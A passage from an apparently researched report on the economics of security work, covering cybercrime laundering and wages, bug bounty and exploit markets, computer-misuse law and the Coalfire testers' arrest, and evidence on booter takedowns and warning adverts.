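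Criminals then have to turn the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, and specialists do this on a large scale. Chainalysis estimated that criminals of all kinds laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). A tester who turned to crime would have to find and trust such people, or risk laundering the money alone. Conti's members were surprisingly careless about laundering. Gray and colleagues found that they sent millions of dollars to exchanges such as Gemini and Binance, which check their customers' identities and can hand records to the police.

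Criminals have trouble trusting each other because they cannot sue a partner who cheats. Herley and Florêncio (2009) argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that cheats, whom criminals call "rippers", act as a tax on every deal in open underground markets. If someone offers stolen card numbers for a tiny fraction of what the accounts hold, the seller either cannot turn them into money or means to cheat the buyer. Well-connected criminals avoid the tax by dealing with people they know, but a skilled newcomer without contacts is left with the open markets.

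Gangs suffer from disloyalty as well. In August 2021 an unhappy Conti affiliate posted the gang's training materials on a criminal forum, half a year before the much larger Conti leak. In 2026 someone leaked the chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Coveware thinks this leak, together with the long fall in the share of victims who pay over stolen data, may push some gangs back to simpler tactics with more predictable results.

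### Where lawful work pays less

These obstacles exist everywhere, but the salary a person gives up varies by country. Conti's average pay of about $1,800 a month would be poor for a programmer in Chicago, but Mimecast, an email security company, puts it at around three times average Russian pay. Programmers usually earn more than other workers, so a fairer comparison is the $800 to $1,200 a month that Recorded Future considers a viable starting salary for an IT specialist in the former Soviet states. Conti paid roughly one and a half to two times that, enough to tempt some people but not others.

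Lusthaus (2018) makes the same argument at length in *Industry of Anonymity*, drawing on interviews with police, security workers and former cybercriminals. Parts of Eastern Europe produced many people with excellent technical training but had too few good jobs for them, and cybercrime became an industry that employed some of the surplus. The World Cybercrime Index, which Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues published in 2024, is broadly consistent with this. It is based on a survey of 92 cybercrime experts, who named the countries they considered the most significant sources. Russia ranked first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria and Romania.

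The United States ranks fourth on the index, which is hard to explain by wages alone. The index covers scams and money laundering as well as technical attacks, so many of the offenders behind a country's score may lack the skills to earn a security salary. It also relies on experts' impressions, which depend on the cases they see. And it cannot separate the effect of low wages from that of weak enforcement, since Russia has both. The FIN7 cases suggest that a hacker's chance of conviction depends heavily on location. Police arrested Hladyr in Dresden and Kolpakov in Spain, and the United States then had to extradite them.

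### What layoffs would predict

If legal pay keeps skilled people from crime, some of those who lose it should turn to crime. The model predicts that layoffs would increase offending most among junior staff, who have the lowest salaries and the least reputation to protect. It also predicts a modest effect where laid-off analysts can find other technical work.

No available data link dismissed security workers to later crimes, and the figures on demand are mixed. Median pay for American analysts rose 3.4%, from $124,910 in 2024, the figure in O*NET's *National Wages*, to $129,180 in 2025. Pay at the 10th percentile rose faster, by almost 8%. Both could rise during layoffs if employers dismissed their lowest-paid staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs will grow by 21% between 2025 and 2035, which is seven times the average for all occupations but down from its previous projection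 of 29% for 2024 to 2034, quoted in ResumeGeni's *Cybersecurity Analyst Salary Guide 2026* (2026). Ransomware attacks reached a record in the same period, but cheap access and the break-up of large gangs explain that at least as well as unemployed defenders turning to crime.

Earlier evidence suggests that any effect of salary or employment may be small. In Amo and colleagues' study, students with higher imaginary salaries asked for only slightly more money to leak a medical record. The Dutch police data showed no clear link between having a job and becoming a cybercrime suspect.

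### People who never do the sum

Many attackers are not after money. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on offenders and found motives that included curiosity, revenge, recognition and the challenge of defeating a security system. It also found low self-control, which makes people give less weight to a prison sentence that may come years later. The evidence is thin, because most studies question students or young people about minor offences. In one survey of people who had used services that knock websites offline for a fee, only 821 of the 59,009 account holders contacted gave answers, often partial. On a scale of 1 to 10, respondents most often rated their own skill 10, and next most often 1.

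Bada and Nurse (2023), in *Exploring Cybercriminal Activities, Behaviors and Profiles*, examined five well-known hackers, none of whom seems to have acted mainly for money. One was a systems administrator who spent his nights breaking into American military and NASA computers to look for evidence of UFOs. He said he "almost wanted to be caught" because the obsession was ruining him, so a higher chance of capture hardly deterred him. Famous cases are a poor sample of all offenders, though, and Bada and Nurse contrast them with ransomware and fraud gangs, where money matters more.

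Becker's model can account for such cases. Psychic income can include the satisfaction of finding a UFO file, and the model also allows for a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. Becker adds that it does not require "lightning-fast calculation", only that enough people respond to costs and benefits for the total number of crimes to change. This defence is fair, but if psychic income can include any satisfaction and willingness can reflect any scruple, the model can explain whatever a person does after the fact and predicts much less beforehand. It is most useful for comparing groups whose pay or risks differ, such as programmers in Russia and America.

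Comparing pay is least useful for explaining people who never consider the crime. In the Osterman survey, far more security workers reported being approached about black hat activity than admitted considering it. Even if everyone who admitted considering it had also been approached, more than four in ten of those approached did not admit considering it. Some may have been too embarrassed to say they were tempted, but for the rest, the size of the offer cannot have mattered much.

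## Why report a flaw when someone else would pay more for it?

A flaw in a popular product is worth money by itself, so security workers can be tempted without joining a gang. Suppose a tester finds a way, in their spare time, to take over a common phone remotely without the owner touching anything. The tester can report the flaw to the maker for nothing, or claim a bounty if the maker pays one. They can sell it to criminals or to an exploit broker, a firm that resells exploits, mostly to governments. They can also use it to attack people themselves, or tell nobody.

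### What each choice pays

Someone who reports a flaw without being paid still gets credit for finding it. Schneier argued in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* (2012) that this was once enough to make researchers publish flaws, because fame was the main reward for finding them.

Bounties add a financial reason to report flaws, and the largest have grown quickly. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million (MacRumors, *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits*, 2025). To earn that sum, the tester in the example would need a complete chain of exploits that works on the latest iPhone. Apple pays up to $1 million if the owner has to click once, and up to $500,000 for an attack on a locked phone in the attacker's hands. Bonuses, such as those for flaws in test versions of its software, can raise the maximum above $5 million.

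Few people earn anything like that, and for most, bounties are a second income. Apple paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers in the roughly five years from 2020, or about $44,000 each. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, compared with $11.8 million to 660 the year before, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. The 2025 average is about $22,900, less than a fifth of the median American security analyst's salary. At a Google hacking event in Las Vegas, 77 reports earned $380,000, or about $4,900 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

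Figures for the other markets are older. *Regulatory Options for the Global Trade in Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fidler, 2014) compared three markets. The term "grey market" here means sales to brokers and governments, and is unrelated to grey hats.

| Market in 2014 | Range of prices | Average |
|---|---|---|
| White (makers and bounty programmes) | $100 to $100,000 | about $2,000 |
| Grey (brokers and governments) | $16,000 to $250,000 | about $20,000 to $50,000 |
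| Black (criminals) | $4,000 to $75,000 | too little data |

In these figures, criminals paid less than brokers, so even a finder who cared only about money had little reason to sell to criminals. The highest prices have since risen. CL0P's first zero-day reportedly cost several times the highest black-market price in the table, and Apple says the spyware its top reward is modelled on costs millions to develop. So a broker could well offer more than $2 million for the same chain.

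White and grey market prices differ partly because the two markets buy different goods. Scary Beast Security's *bug bounties vs black grey markets* (2011) points out that brokers and criminals buy exploits, while bounty programmes reward people for reporting vulnerabilities and do not try to outbid anyone. Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit can take much longer than finding it. Apple's newest rewards are closer to a broker's terms, with the highest payments for working exploit chains and proportionally less for single links.

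Using the flaw brings in less than it seems to, because the tester has to do all the work of extortion and laundering. Keeping it earns nothing, but some people who don't plan to use a flaw still keep it to themselves because they fear legal action or cannot work out whom to tell. Help Net Security's *What motivates hackers and what makes them walk away*, which summarises research by the bounty platform Bugcrowd, adds that silence from the organisation can stop a finder from reporting.

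### Charlie Miller tries to sell two exploits

Charlie Miller had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years when he tried to sell a zero-day exploit to a lawful buyer. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes how badly the attempt went, even with his contacts.

In the summer of 2005, Miller found a flaw in a common Linux program that would let an attacker break in remotely. His former employer spent more than eight months reviewing whether he could release it. A friend with government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies in return for 10% of the price. One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he should have asked for more. But it would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and it did not yet. Miller handed over the exploit so that the buyer could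 adapt it. Two weeks later he had still not been paid, although the buyer had everything it needed. He settled for $50,000 without the condition, and the cheque arrived in September 2006.

Miller's second sale failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, and Miller offered to help sell it. He guessed a government might pay $50,000 and a company $20,000. Offers started at $5,000, and he eventually agreed on $12,000 with a security company outside the United States. Then he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw 24 days after the acquaintance found it, which made the exploit worthless.

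Miller could not reliably tell what either exploit was worth. The prices he collected suggested that a flaw in Internet Explorer might fetch anything from $5,000 to $250,000. He also could not easily prove that an exploit worked. A buyer who watches it run on the seller's computer cannot tell whether the seller has rigged the machine, and a buyer who supplies the computer can record the attack and copy it. Even a description may give too much away, because an expert who learns that a flaw affects every version after 3.21a can compare that version with the one before and look for it.

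Miller suggested a cumbersome way around this. The buyer and seller would meet, and the buyer would install fresh software on the seller's hardware. The seller would attack it over a direct cable, then take the hardware home. A skilled seller could still cheat by tampering with the hardware beforehand.

Once a buyer has seen an exploit, the seller may struggle to prove who found it. While Miller waited for the $80,000, he published a hash of his exploit, a short fingerprint computed from the file. He put it inside a fake message asking for the contact details of a hacker called "Gobbles". The hash would have proved that he had the file on that date, but it could not have made anyone pay him. His last resort would have been to publish the flaw, which would have destroyed its value for both sides. *The Bazaar, the Maharaja's Ultimatum, and the Shadow of the Future*, a 2015 game theory study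 of the market, lists the threat of publication among the proposed remedies, along with escrow services and reputation scores.

Buyers also have reason to be wary, because a seller still knows about the flaw after the sale and may sell it again or report it to the maker under another name. The owner of one company that bought exploits told a reporter, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these risks can reduce a price. Suppose a broker offers $100,000, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone else finds the flaw or an update removes it. One broker told Miller that sales usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. After 60 days, the chance that the flaw still works is about 55%. If one buyer in five fails to pay and a middleman takes 10%, the offer is worth about $39,000 on average. After 120 days it is worth about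 $22,000. A bounty hunter can send in a report on the first day, so delay matters much less, but the report may still earn nothing. If that happens 30% of the time, the bounty has to be about $56,000 to match the 60-day sale.

These discounts explain why a seller might turn down a price two or three times higher, but not one ten or twenty times higher, which Fidler's averages imply brokers paid. The discounts have probably shrunk. Schneier wrote in 2012 that the market had matured substantially since Miller's attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* describes a trainer in exploit writing who regularly sells his own work, usually through intermediaries. A regular seller knows the buyers and has a reputation to protect, so Miller's difficulties now apply mostly to newcomers.

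Makers can remove most of these difficulties because they publish their rules and finders know whom they are dealing with. Apple has gone furthest by building markers called Target Flags into its operating systems. Capturing a flag proves that the researcher gained a particular kind of control, and each kind has a corresponding reward. Apple can check the flag automatically and pay before it has a fix ready. The researcher still has to reveal the flaw before being paid, but Apple has much less room to argue about what it is worth.

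### Conscience as part of the price

Some people who find flaws refuse to sell them on any terms. Brian Gorenc ran the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and passes them on to the makers of the affected products. According to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018), he said in a talk that researchers could choose to make a lot of money, behave morally for less, or go "fully black".

Philosophers and security researchers do not all agree that selling is always wrong. *Markets for zero-day exploits* (Egelman, Herley and van Oorschot, 2013) reports on a workshop panel that discussed the ethics of exploit sales, along with bounties. In *Ethics of the software vulnerabilities and exploits market*, Wolf and Fresco think that whether a sale is acceptable depends on the product and on what its maker already knows. They argue that trading an exploit is generally acceptable once the flaw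 is no longer a zero-day, but that selling an undisclosed flaw in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and repair, is justified only in very few cases.

Money also affects what people's consciences allow. One white hat, interviewed for a 2026 study, said that he would now probably report a flaw because he did not need the money, but that ten or fifteen years earlier "I would've taken every dollar I could get". Another had turned down a mysterious buyer whose offer would have moved his whole family out of a poor neighbourhood. Park and Park (2026) quote both men in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* and build a mathematical model in which such differences determine who finds a flaw first.

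### Who finds the flaw first?

Security experts have long distrusted "security by obscurity", or trying to protect a product by hiding how it works, mostly because of experience. Park and Park's model adds an argument based on incentives. It compares what each hacker would gain from reporting a flaw, such as a bounty, credit or the satisfaction of protecting people, with what they would gain from exploiting it, after allowing for fear and guilt. Hackers count as "good" if they would gain more from reporting and "bad" if they would gain more from exploiting. The labels therefore describe choices, and a hacker who loses a salary could move from "good" to "bad".

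Hackers then choose a product to examine. An open product costs nothing to examine, because its maker explains how it works, welcomes researchers and perhaps pays them. A closed product costs k, in time, equipment or legal risk. If several hackers examine the same product, each one's chance of finding the flaw first depends on skill:

chance of being first = own weight ÷ total weight of everyone examining it

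The weight rises with skill. A hacker who values a find at V chooses the closed product when

V × (chance of being first there − chance of being first at the open product) > k

Each hacker's best choice depends on what the others do. Park and Park look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice.

Take two equally skilled hackers and invented numbers. Each has a 20% chance of being bad. Good hackers value a find at $30,000 and bad ones at $100,000, and the closed product costs $20,000 to examine. Suppose that good hackers choose the open product and bad ones the closed product. Each hacker then has an 80% chance of meeting the other at the open product and a 20% chance at the closed one, which produces these expected gains:

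| | Open product | Closed product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being first | 60% | 90% |
| Good hacker's expected gain | $18,000 | $7,000 |
| Bad hacker's expected gain | $60,000 | $70,000 |

Neither type of hacker wants to switch, so this is an equilibrium. Hiding the closed product keeps out only the hackers who would have reported its flaw, so only attackers examine it. They do so whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, which happens 36% of the time. Good hackers find the open product's flaw first 96% of the time, and attackers never do.

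Real hackers do not divide so neatly, and the general version of the model allows any number of hackers and products and lets the value each hacker puts on a find vary widely. In this version, a good and a bad hacker with the same skill and the same potential gain make the same choice. But bad hackers are more likely to have a lot to gain, so more of them think a closed product is worth the effort. Park and Park prove that attackers therefore account for a larger share of the finds in closed products than in open ones.

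That proof covers only the share of flaws that attackers find. Attackers might find a larger share of the flaws in closed products but fewer flaws altogether, because fewer people look. To show that attackers are also more likely to find a given closed product's flaw first, Park and Park have to assume that there are enough hackers for somebody to examine nearly every product, and that the largest gains go mostly to attackers. The number of hackers does not have to be huge. If an average of five examine each product, the chance that nobody examines a given one is under 1%.

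Several other assumptions matter, and the results can change without them:

- *The closed product is worth attacking.* In the example, if examining it cost $60,000, a bad hacker who had it to themselves would expect $40,000, less than the $50,000 from competing for the open product. Everyone would leave the closed product alone, and obscurity would work.
- *Attackers gain more.* If bounties, credit and conscience were worth as much to good hackers as crime is to bad ones, closed products would no longer attract a larger share of attackers.
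- *Open products are free to examine, at least for some good hackers.* If everyone has to pay even a little, then as the number of hackers grows, only those with the most to gain will examine anything. The mix of good and bad hackers becomes the same everywhere, and the result may fail. Park and Park expect it to survive with realistic numbers of hackers, and they note that people often find flaws by accident, which costs nothing.
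- *Good and bad hackers are equally skilled.* A large difference could strengthen or weaken the result.
- *Makers fix what people report.* The model stops when someone finds the flaw. A report that the maker ignores protects nobody, and an attacker may find the same flaw later.

Park and Park offer no data on who finds flaws first, and such data would be hard to collect because successful attackers rarely announce themselves. The model is still useful for thinking about bounties. A maker can attract honest finders by raising what they gain or by making it easier for them to look, while a programme that treats them badly discourages them.

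### Why bounty hunters give up

Bounty hunters say that programmes often treat them badly. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed 56 of them in 2019 for *The Hackers' Viewpoint*, using open questions that allowed several answers. Asked what would make them stop working on a programme, 30 mentioned slow replies or none, and 23 mentioned difficult managers. Complaints about how programmes judged reports came from 26, for example that a programme had rated a flaw as less serious than the hunter thought and paid less for it.

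Only two of the 56 bounty hunters mentioned terms that forbid them to publish their work even after a fix. These terms may matter more than that suggests, because six hunters said they considered a programme's publication rules when choosing where to work, and some had probably avoided restrictive programmes from the start. Hunters who cannot publish also lose the credit they are supposed to get along with the money, and 14 of the 56 counted reputation among the benefits of the work.

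Money was the most common benefit, named by 42 respondents, but 32 also valued learning and 20 enjoyed the work. Only five mentioned helping others. The rest were not necessarily indifferent to harm, since the researchers asked what people gained from bounties, not why they avoided crime. More than half spent ten hours a week or less hunting for bugs. People like these can stop when a programme annoys them, and the survey offers no evidence that they turn to criminals instead.

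Even a well-run bug bounty programme wastes a lot of its hunters' time. Fulton, Katcher and colleagues explain in *Vulnerability Discovery for All* that programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. Hunters also cannot know in advance whether a product has a flaw to find. A tester with a salary can accept these risks, but they make bounty hunting a poor choice for someone who needs the money this month.

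### Too many reports

AI tools have made these problems worse by making reports much easier to write. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about trivial problems and others about flaws that did not exist. By early October it had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software because invalid submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The pause is temporary (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report flaws in widely used open-source software, had paused new reports in the spring.

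A false report takes almost no effort to send, but someone still has to check it. If each check takes an hour, reviewers spend two hours per real flaw when half the reports are genuine, and twenty hours when only one in twenty is. Honest finders then wait longer for an answer, and waiting was already the most common reason for quitting in Akgul and colleagues' survey.

Some of the new reports are genuine, but these cause trouble too. Keverenge notes that Google's AI agents have found flaws that people had missed for years. When several people use AI tools to find the same flaw, more hunters report it too late and earn nothing. People who sell flaws to brokers should suffer as well, because a flaw that others can easily find will not stay secret through months of negotiation.

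Park and Park discuss two ways AI could widen the gap between honest and criminal gains. Reporting would become less satisfying if makers were too busy to fix the flaws people report, and exploiting would become more profitable if AI made it cheaper to turn a flaw into an attack. Exploit prices might also fall as more people find flaws to sell, which would offset some of the attackers' gain. Park and Park do not model any of this, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

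Google has responded by paying less for common flaws and more for rare ones. In the spring of 2026 it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut Chrome's base reward for memory-safety flaws, a common kind of programming error, to $500, according to SecurityWeek. A complete chain of exploits against Chrome still earns up to $250,000. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes the aim as rewarding quality over quantity. Google expects to pay out more in total in 2026 than in 2025, but the cuts will probably hurt beginners most, because they mostly find ordinary flaws and have the most to learn from reporting them.

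## How does the law restrain attackers, and what does it do to honest researchers?

A thief and a bug bounty hunter who strays outside a programme's rules can commit the same offence, because neither has the owner's permission. Fear of prosecution presumably keeps some people out of crime, but the measured effects of police action on attackers are modest and usually fade within weeks. The law's effects on honest researchers are easier to see, as some abandon projects or keep flaws to themselves because publishing a finding would identify them to the product's maker, who could sue.

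### Access without authorisation

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) both depend on whether the person had permission. A person commits the basic British offence by making a computer do something to try to reach a program or data they know they have no authority to reach. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. More serious offences cover breaking in to commit another crime, such as fraud, and damaging or disrupting the computer.

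Two provisions of the American Act matter most for security work. One covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information, and the other covers causing damage. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), a paper on testing AI systems for weaknesses, describes both as exceptionally broad. When it appeared, American courts disagreed about whether people with a valid login exceeded their authorised access by breaking the terms of service. If they did, a researcher could commit a crime by testing a website in a way its terms forbade.

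The Supreme Court settled much of this in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States. A police officer had used his own login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. The ruling helps researchers who break only a website's terms. Insiders who misuse data they were entitled to see may now also fall outside the CFAA, although laws on fraud and trade secrets still apply to them. The ruling does not help people who get into systems they had no right to enter.

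The table applies the basic British offence to four people. Intent to harm can make the charge more serious, but whether there is an offence depends on permission.

| Person | Had permission | Meant harm | Basic offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who keeps to the scope | Yes | No | No |
| Tester who knowingly goes beyond it | No | No | Yes |
| Grey hat who breaks in and tells the owner | No | No | Yes |
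| Thief | No | Yes | Yes, and probably heavier ones |

A signed scope gives a tester permission. At the large American hospital, it let the testers log in with an employee's password, which would otherwise have been a crime. But permission has to come from someone entitled to control access, so the hospital's signature covered only its own systems. If the testers had followed a connection into a supplier's network, they would have needed the supplier's permission as well.

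### Contracts, damages and insurance

Researchers can also face civil claims from private parties, which can lead to damages or a court order but not prison. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists eight areas of American law that can cause trouble: copyright, contract, defamation, trade secrets, wiretapping, export controls, the CFAA (which also lets victims sue) and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing the locks on software. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and colleagues, 2025) adds fraud, a risk for researchers who use deception, for example by opening accounts under false names.

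Contract is probably the easiest of these to breach, because people agree to terms they have not read. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, note that software licences increasingly forbid customers to take a product apart to see how it works, which is often the first step in finding a flaw.

Companies seldom sue researchers. According to Park and Albert, a lawsuit costs money and can make a company look like a bully, so companies are more likely to send a letter demanding that the researcher stop. Companies with experienced security teams send fewer of these letters because they know threats discourage future reports. Large organisations without that expertise are more likely to respond to a report with a threat.

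For a hired tester, a contract is mostly protection. NIST's testing manual recommends involving lawyers in intrusive tests, and mentions clauses that limit liability or provide an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's list of targets wrongly includes a server belonging to its supplier, and the test knocks that server out for a day at a cost of $400,000. The supplier signed nothing, so it can sue the testing firm, and no limit on damages in the hospital's contract will stop it. Who finally pays depends on whose mistake it was:

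- If the hospital promised to indemnify the firm for errors in the list, the hospital pays the $400,000.
- If the list was right and a tester typed a wrong address, the firm pays, and its professional liability insurance covers the loss above an agreed excess.
- If the tester attacked the supplier on purpose, the insurer will normally refuse, because these policies usually exclude deliberate crimes.

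These clauses only move money around. They cannot stop a police officer from making an arrest, as two testers found out in Iowa.

### Two testers in a courthouse

In September 2019 Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire, broke into the Dallas County courthouse at night. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the firm to test the security of its computers and buildings. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the job covered five locations and the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At one of the other buildings a state trooper came across them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

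DeMercurio and Wynn, two security testers, found a courthouse door unlocked, closed it, and then got past it to document the weakness. The alarm went off, and they waited for a response. Six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go, but they stayed to answer questions. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them taken to jail. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), says in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that Leonard spent less than a minute with them before making that decision.

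Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possessing burglary tools, felonies that carried up to seven years in prison. The testers say that the sheriff did not tell the magistrate the state had hired them, and that their bond was ten times the normal amount. The magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them if she had known. Prosecutors reduced the charges the next month, as Dark Reading reported in *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*, and dropped them at the end of January 2020. On January 21, 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the county and the sheriff agreed to settle the men's lawsuit for $600,000.

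Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributes the arrest to a miscommunication between local police and the courts, while Diaz says his clients were caught in a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. Both statements about the settlement come from the testers' side, and the settlement did not establish who was right. Whichever explanation is correct, the testers had written permission from a real client. Six officers accepted it, but the sheriff, who could overrule them, did not.

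Diaz also says that the Judicial Branch distanced itself from the testers when the trouble started. The testers could not hold it responsible in court because state law gives it immunity, so an indemnity from such a client may protect testers less than it appears to.

Telling the local police beforehand is a precaution, but it can make a test less realistic, so the client had wanted to keep this one from law enforcement. Iowa responded to the affair by restricting such tests, and De Mercurio and Wynn say this has left the state less able to find the weaknesses they reported.

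### Closing the attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of how police action affects computer crime come from studies of booters, websites where customers pay, typically $10 to $20 a month, to flood someone else's connection with traffic until it fails. Many of the customers are young people trying to knock an opponent out of an online game. Booters are useful to study because the attacks are numerous and leave traces that researchers can count.

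Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used two sets of counts. One came from decoy machines that booters unwittingly used to bounce traffic at their victims, and the other from the running totals that booters publish to impress customers. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the weekly attacks recorded by the decoys between June 2016 and April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend × week + effect of the month + effect of the event

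The trend was 0.010, so attacks grew by about 1% a week. The effect of an event is the gap between actual attacks and the level predicted from the season and the trend. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the effect was −0.393 on the log scale, or roughly 32% fewer attacks than expected (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). Five events coincided with significant drops.

| Event | Date | Attacks compared with expected | Duration |
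|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closed its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentenced a teenager over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police took down the booter Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US courts sentenced the men behind the Mirai attack network, among other events | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seized 15 booter domains, with three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

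The researchers looked for unusual drops first and matched them to events afterwards, so some drops may have had other causes. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The Webstresser takedown had no significant effect on attacks against Russia, where users had little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, apparently in revenge for the Dutch police leading the operation. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, separately measured the effect of the December 2018 operation, using traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary fall.

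A larger campaign had a shorter effect. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, and police seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined four sets of attack counts with records of visits to the seized sites. The first wave cut attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks, and the second had no clear effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back within about two days. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the researchers treat the first wave's estimated effect as an upper limit.

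The campaign did damage the market in other ways. The replacement sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and some operators quit. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them they were breaking the law. These drew about 7,000 visits in two months, most of them in a short burst.

### Warning adverts

The cheapest intervention may have worked best, at least for a while. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

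The adverts were not assigned at random, but the United States is a reasonable comparison because its users share a language and many online communities with British users. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks on each country to 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British index rose with a slope of 3.2 and the American index with a slope of 5.3. While the adverts ran, the American slope increased to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on Britain stopped growing. They began to rise again a few months after the campaign ended. The vDOS teenager was sentenced at about the time the adverts began, but the effect in Britain lasted only three weeks, too short to explain six months or more without growth.

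Police later ran similar adverts in other European countries, with mixed short-term results. This is a reason for caution about the first success, which came from one campaign in one country.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts frightened people in the usual sense. Booter users tend to believe that the attacks do little harm and are effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted that belief when someone was first looking for a booter. If so, the campaign mainly informed newcomers, and regular customers may have gone on as before.

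### Likely punishment or long punishment

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of conviction deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the sentence does. The booter evidence does not show that long sentences work. Attacks fell by 40% after Mirai's creators received probation and community service, and one of them later got six months of home confinement. The vDOS teenager received a suspended sentence. The heaviest of these sentences went to the 19-year-old behind Titaniumstresser, whose customers had reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. A British court jailed him for 24 months, later reduced to 21, and there was no significant drop in attacks afterwards.

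Three cases are weak evidence, especially since other events complicate the Mirai result. But Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect, which agrees with a long line of criminology research finding that harsh sentences deter few people. They also cite a study of online drug markets that found revenue rose after highly publicised sentences.

It is harder to show that a greater chance of capture deters attackers. Takedowns frighten operators and users, and discussions on underground forums suggest that the 2022 campaign made some of them feel less safe. But takedowns also remove booters, so attacks may fall because customers cannot find a working one, not because they are afraid. Closing the HackForums section had the longest effect in the table, and it involved no arrests.

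### Would experts respond in the same way?

Most of these results probably do not apply to security professionals. Someone who can carry out an attack without help does not need a booter and loses nothing when police close one. Professionals also know the law, since they sign documents about authorisation before every test, so they would learn nothing new from an advert.

Booter users are careless, too. Only about 2% of the visits to the seized sites in Vu and colleagues' data came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. One customer, probably a reseller, kept sending attack orders for months, apparently without noticing that police had seized the site. An expert would be harder to trace and might well believe that, which would weaken any threat that depends on the attacker being caught.

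However, even an arrest or a short sentence could end an expert's career, which depends on clients' trust. Sentence length may therefore matter even less to professionals than to booter users, and the chance of exposure may matter more. No study has tested this on skilled offenders.

Honest researchers, however, expect to be identified, so their behavior is evidence of how skilled people act in that position. *Above the Parapets* (2026), by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, quotes one as saying, "Researchers publish their results; bad actors don't."

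### Flaws that stay secret

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues studied how companies respond when researchers ask permission to test their products. Four established researchers, two academic and two independent, wrote to 75 makers of consumer products, such as printers and smart home devices, asking to test one product from each. Some companies agreed, but most were unwilling to give up the right to sue, and either avoided the question or attached significant restrictions. Companies also treated academics and independent researchers differently. Three other people who had agreed to send the letters withdrew, two of them partly because they feared retaliation by companies. In a separate survey of more than 100 researchers, almost a quarter had faced legal threats or legal action over their work.

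*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the fullest account of what this does to people. Park also wrote the legal guide with Albert. She and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents over three decades. They also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers.

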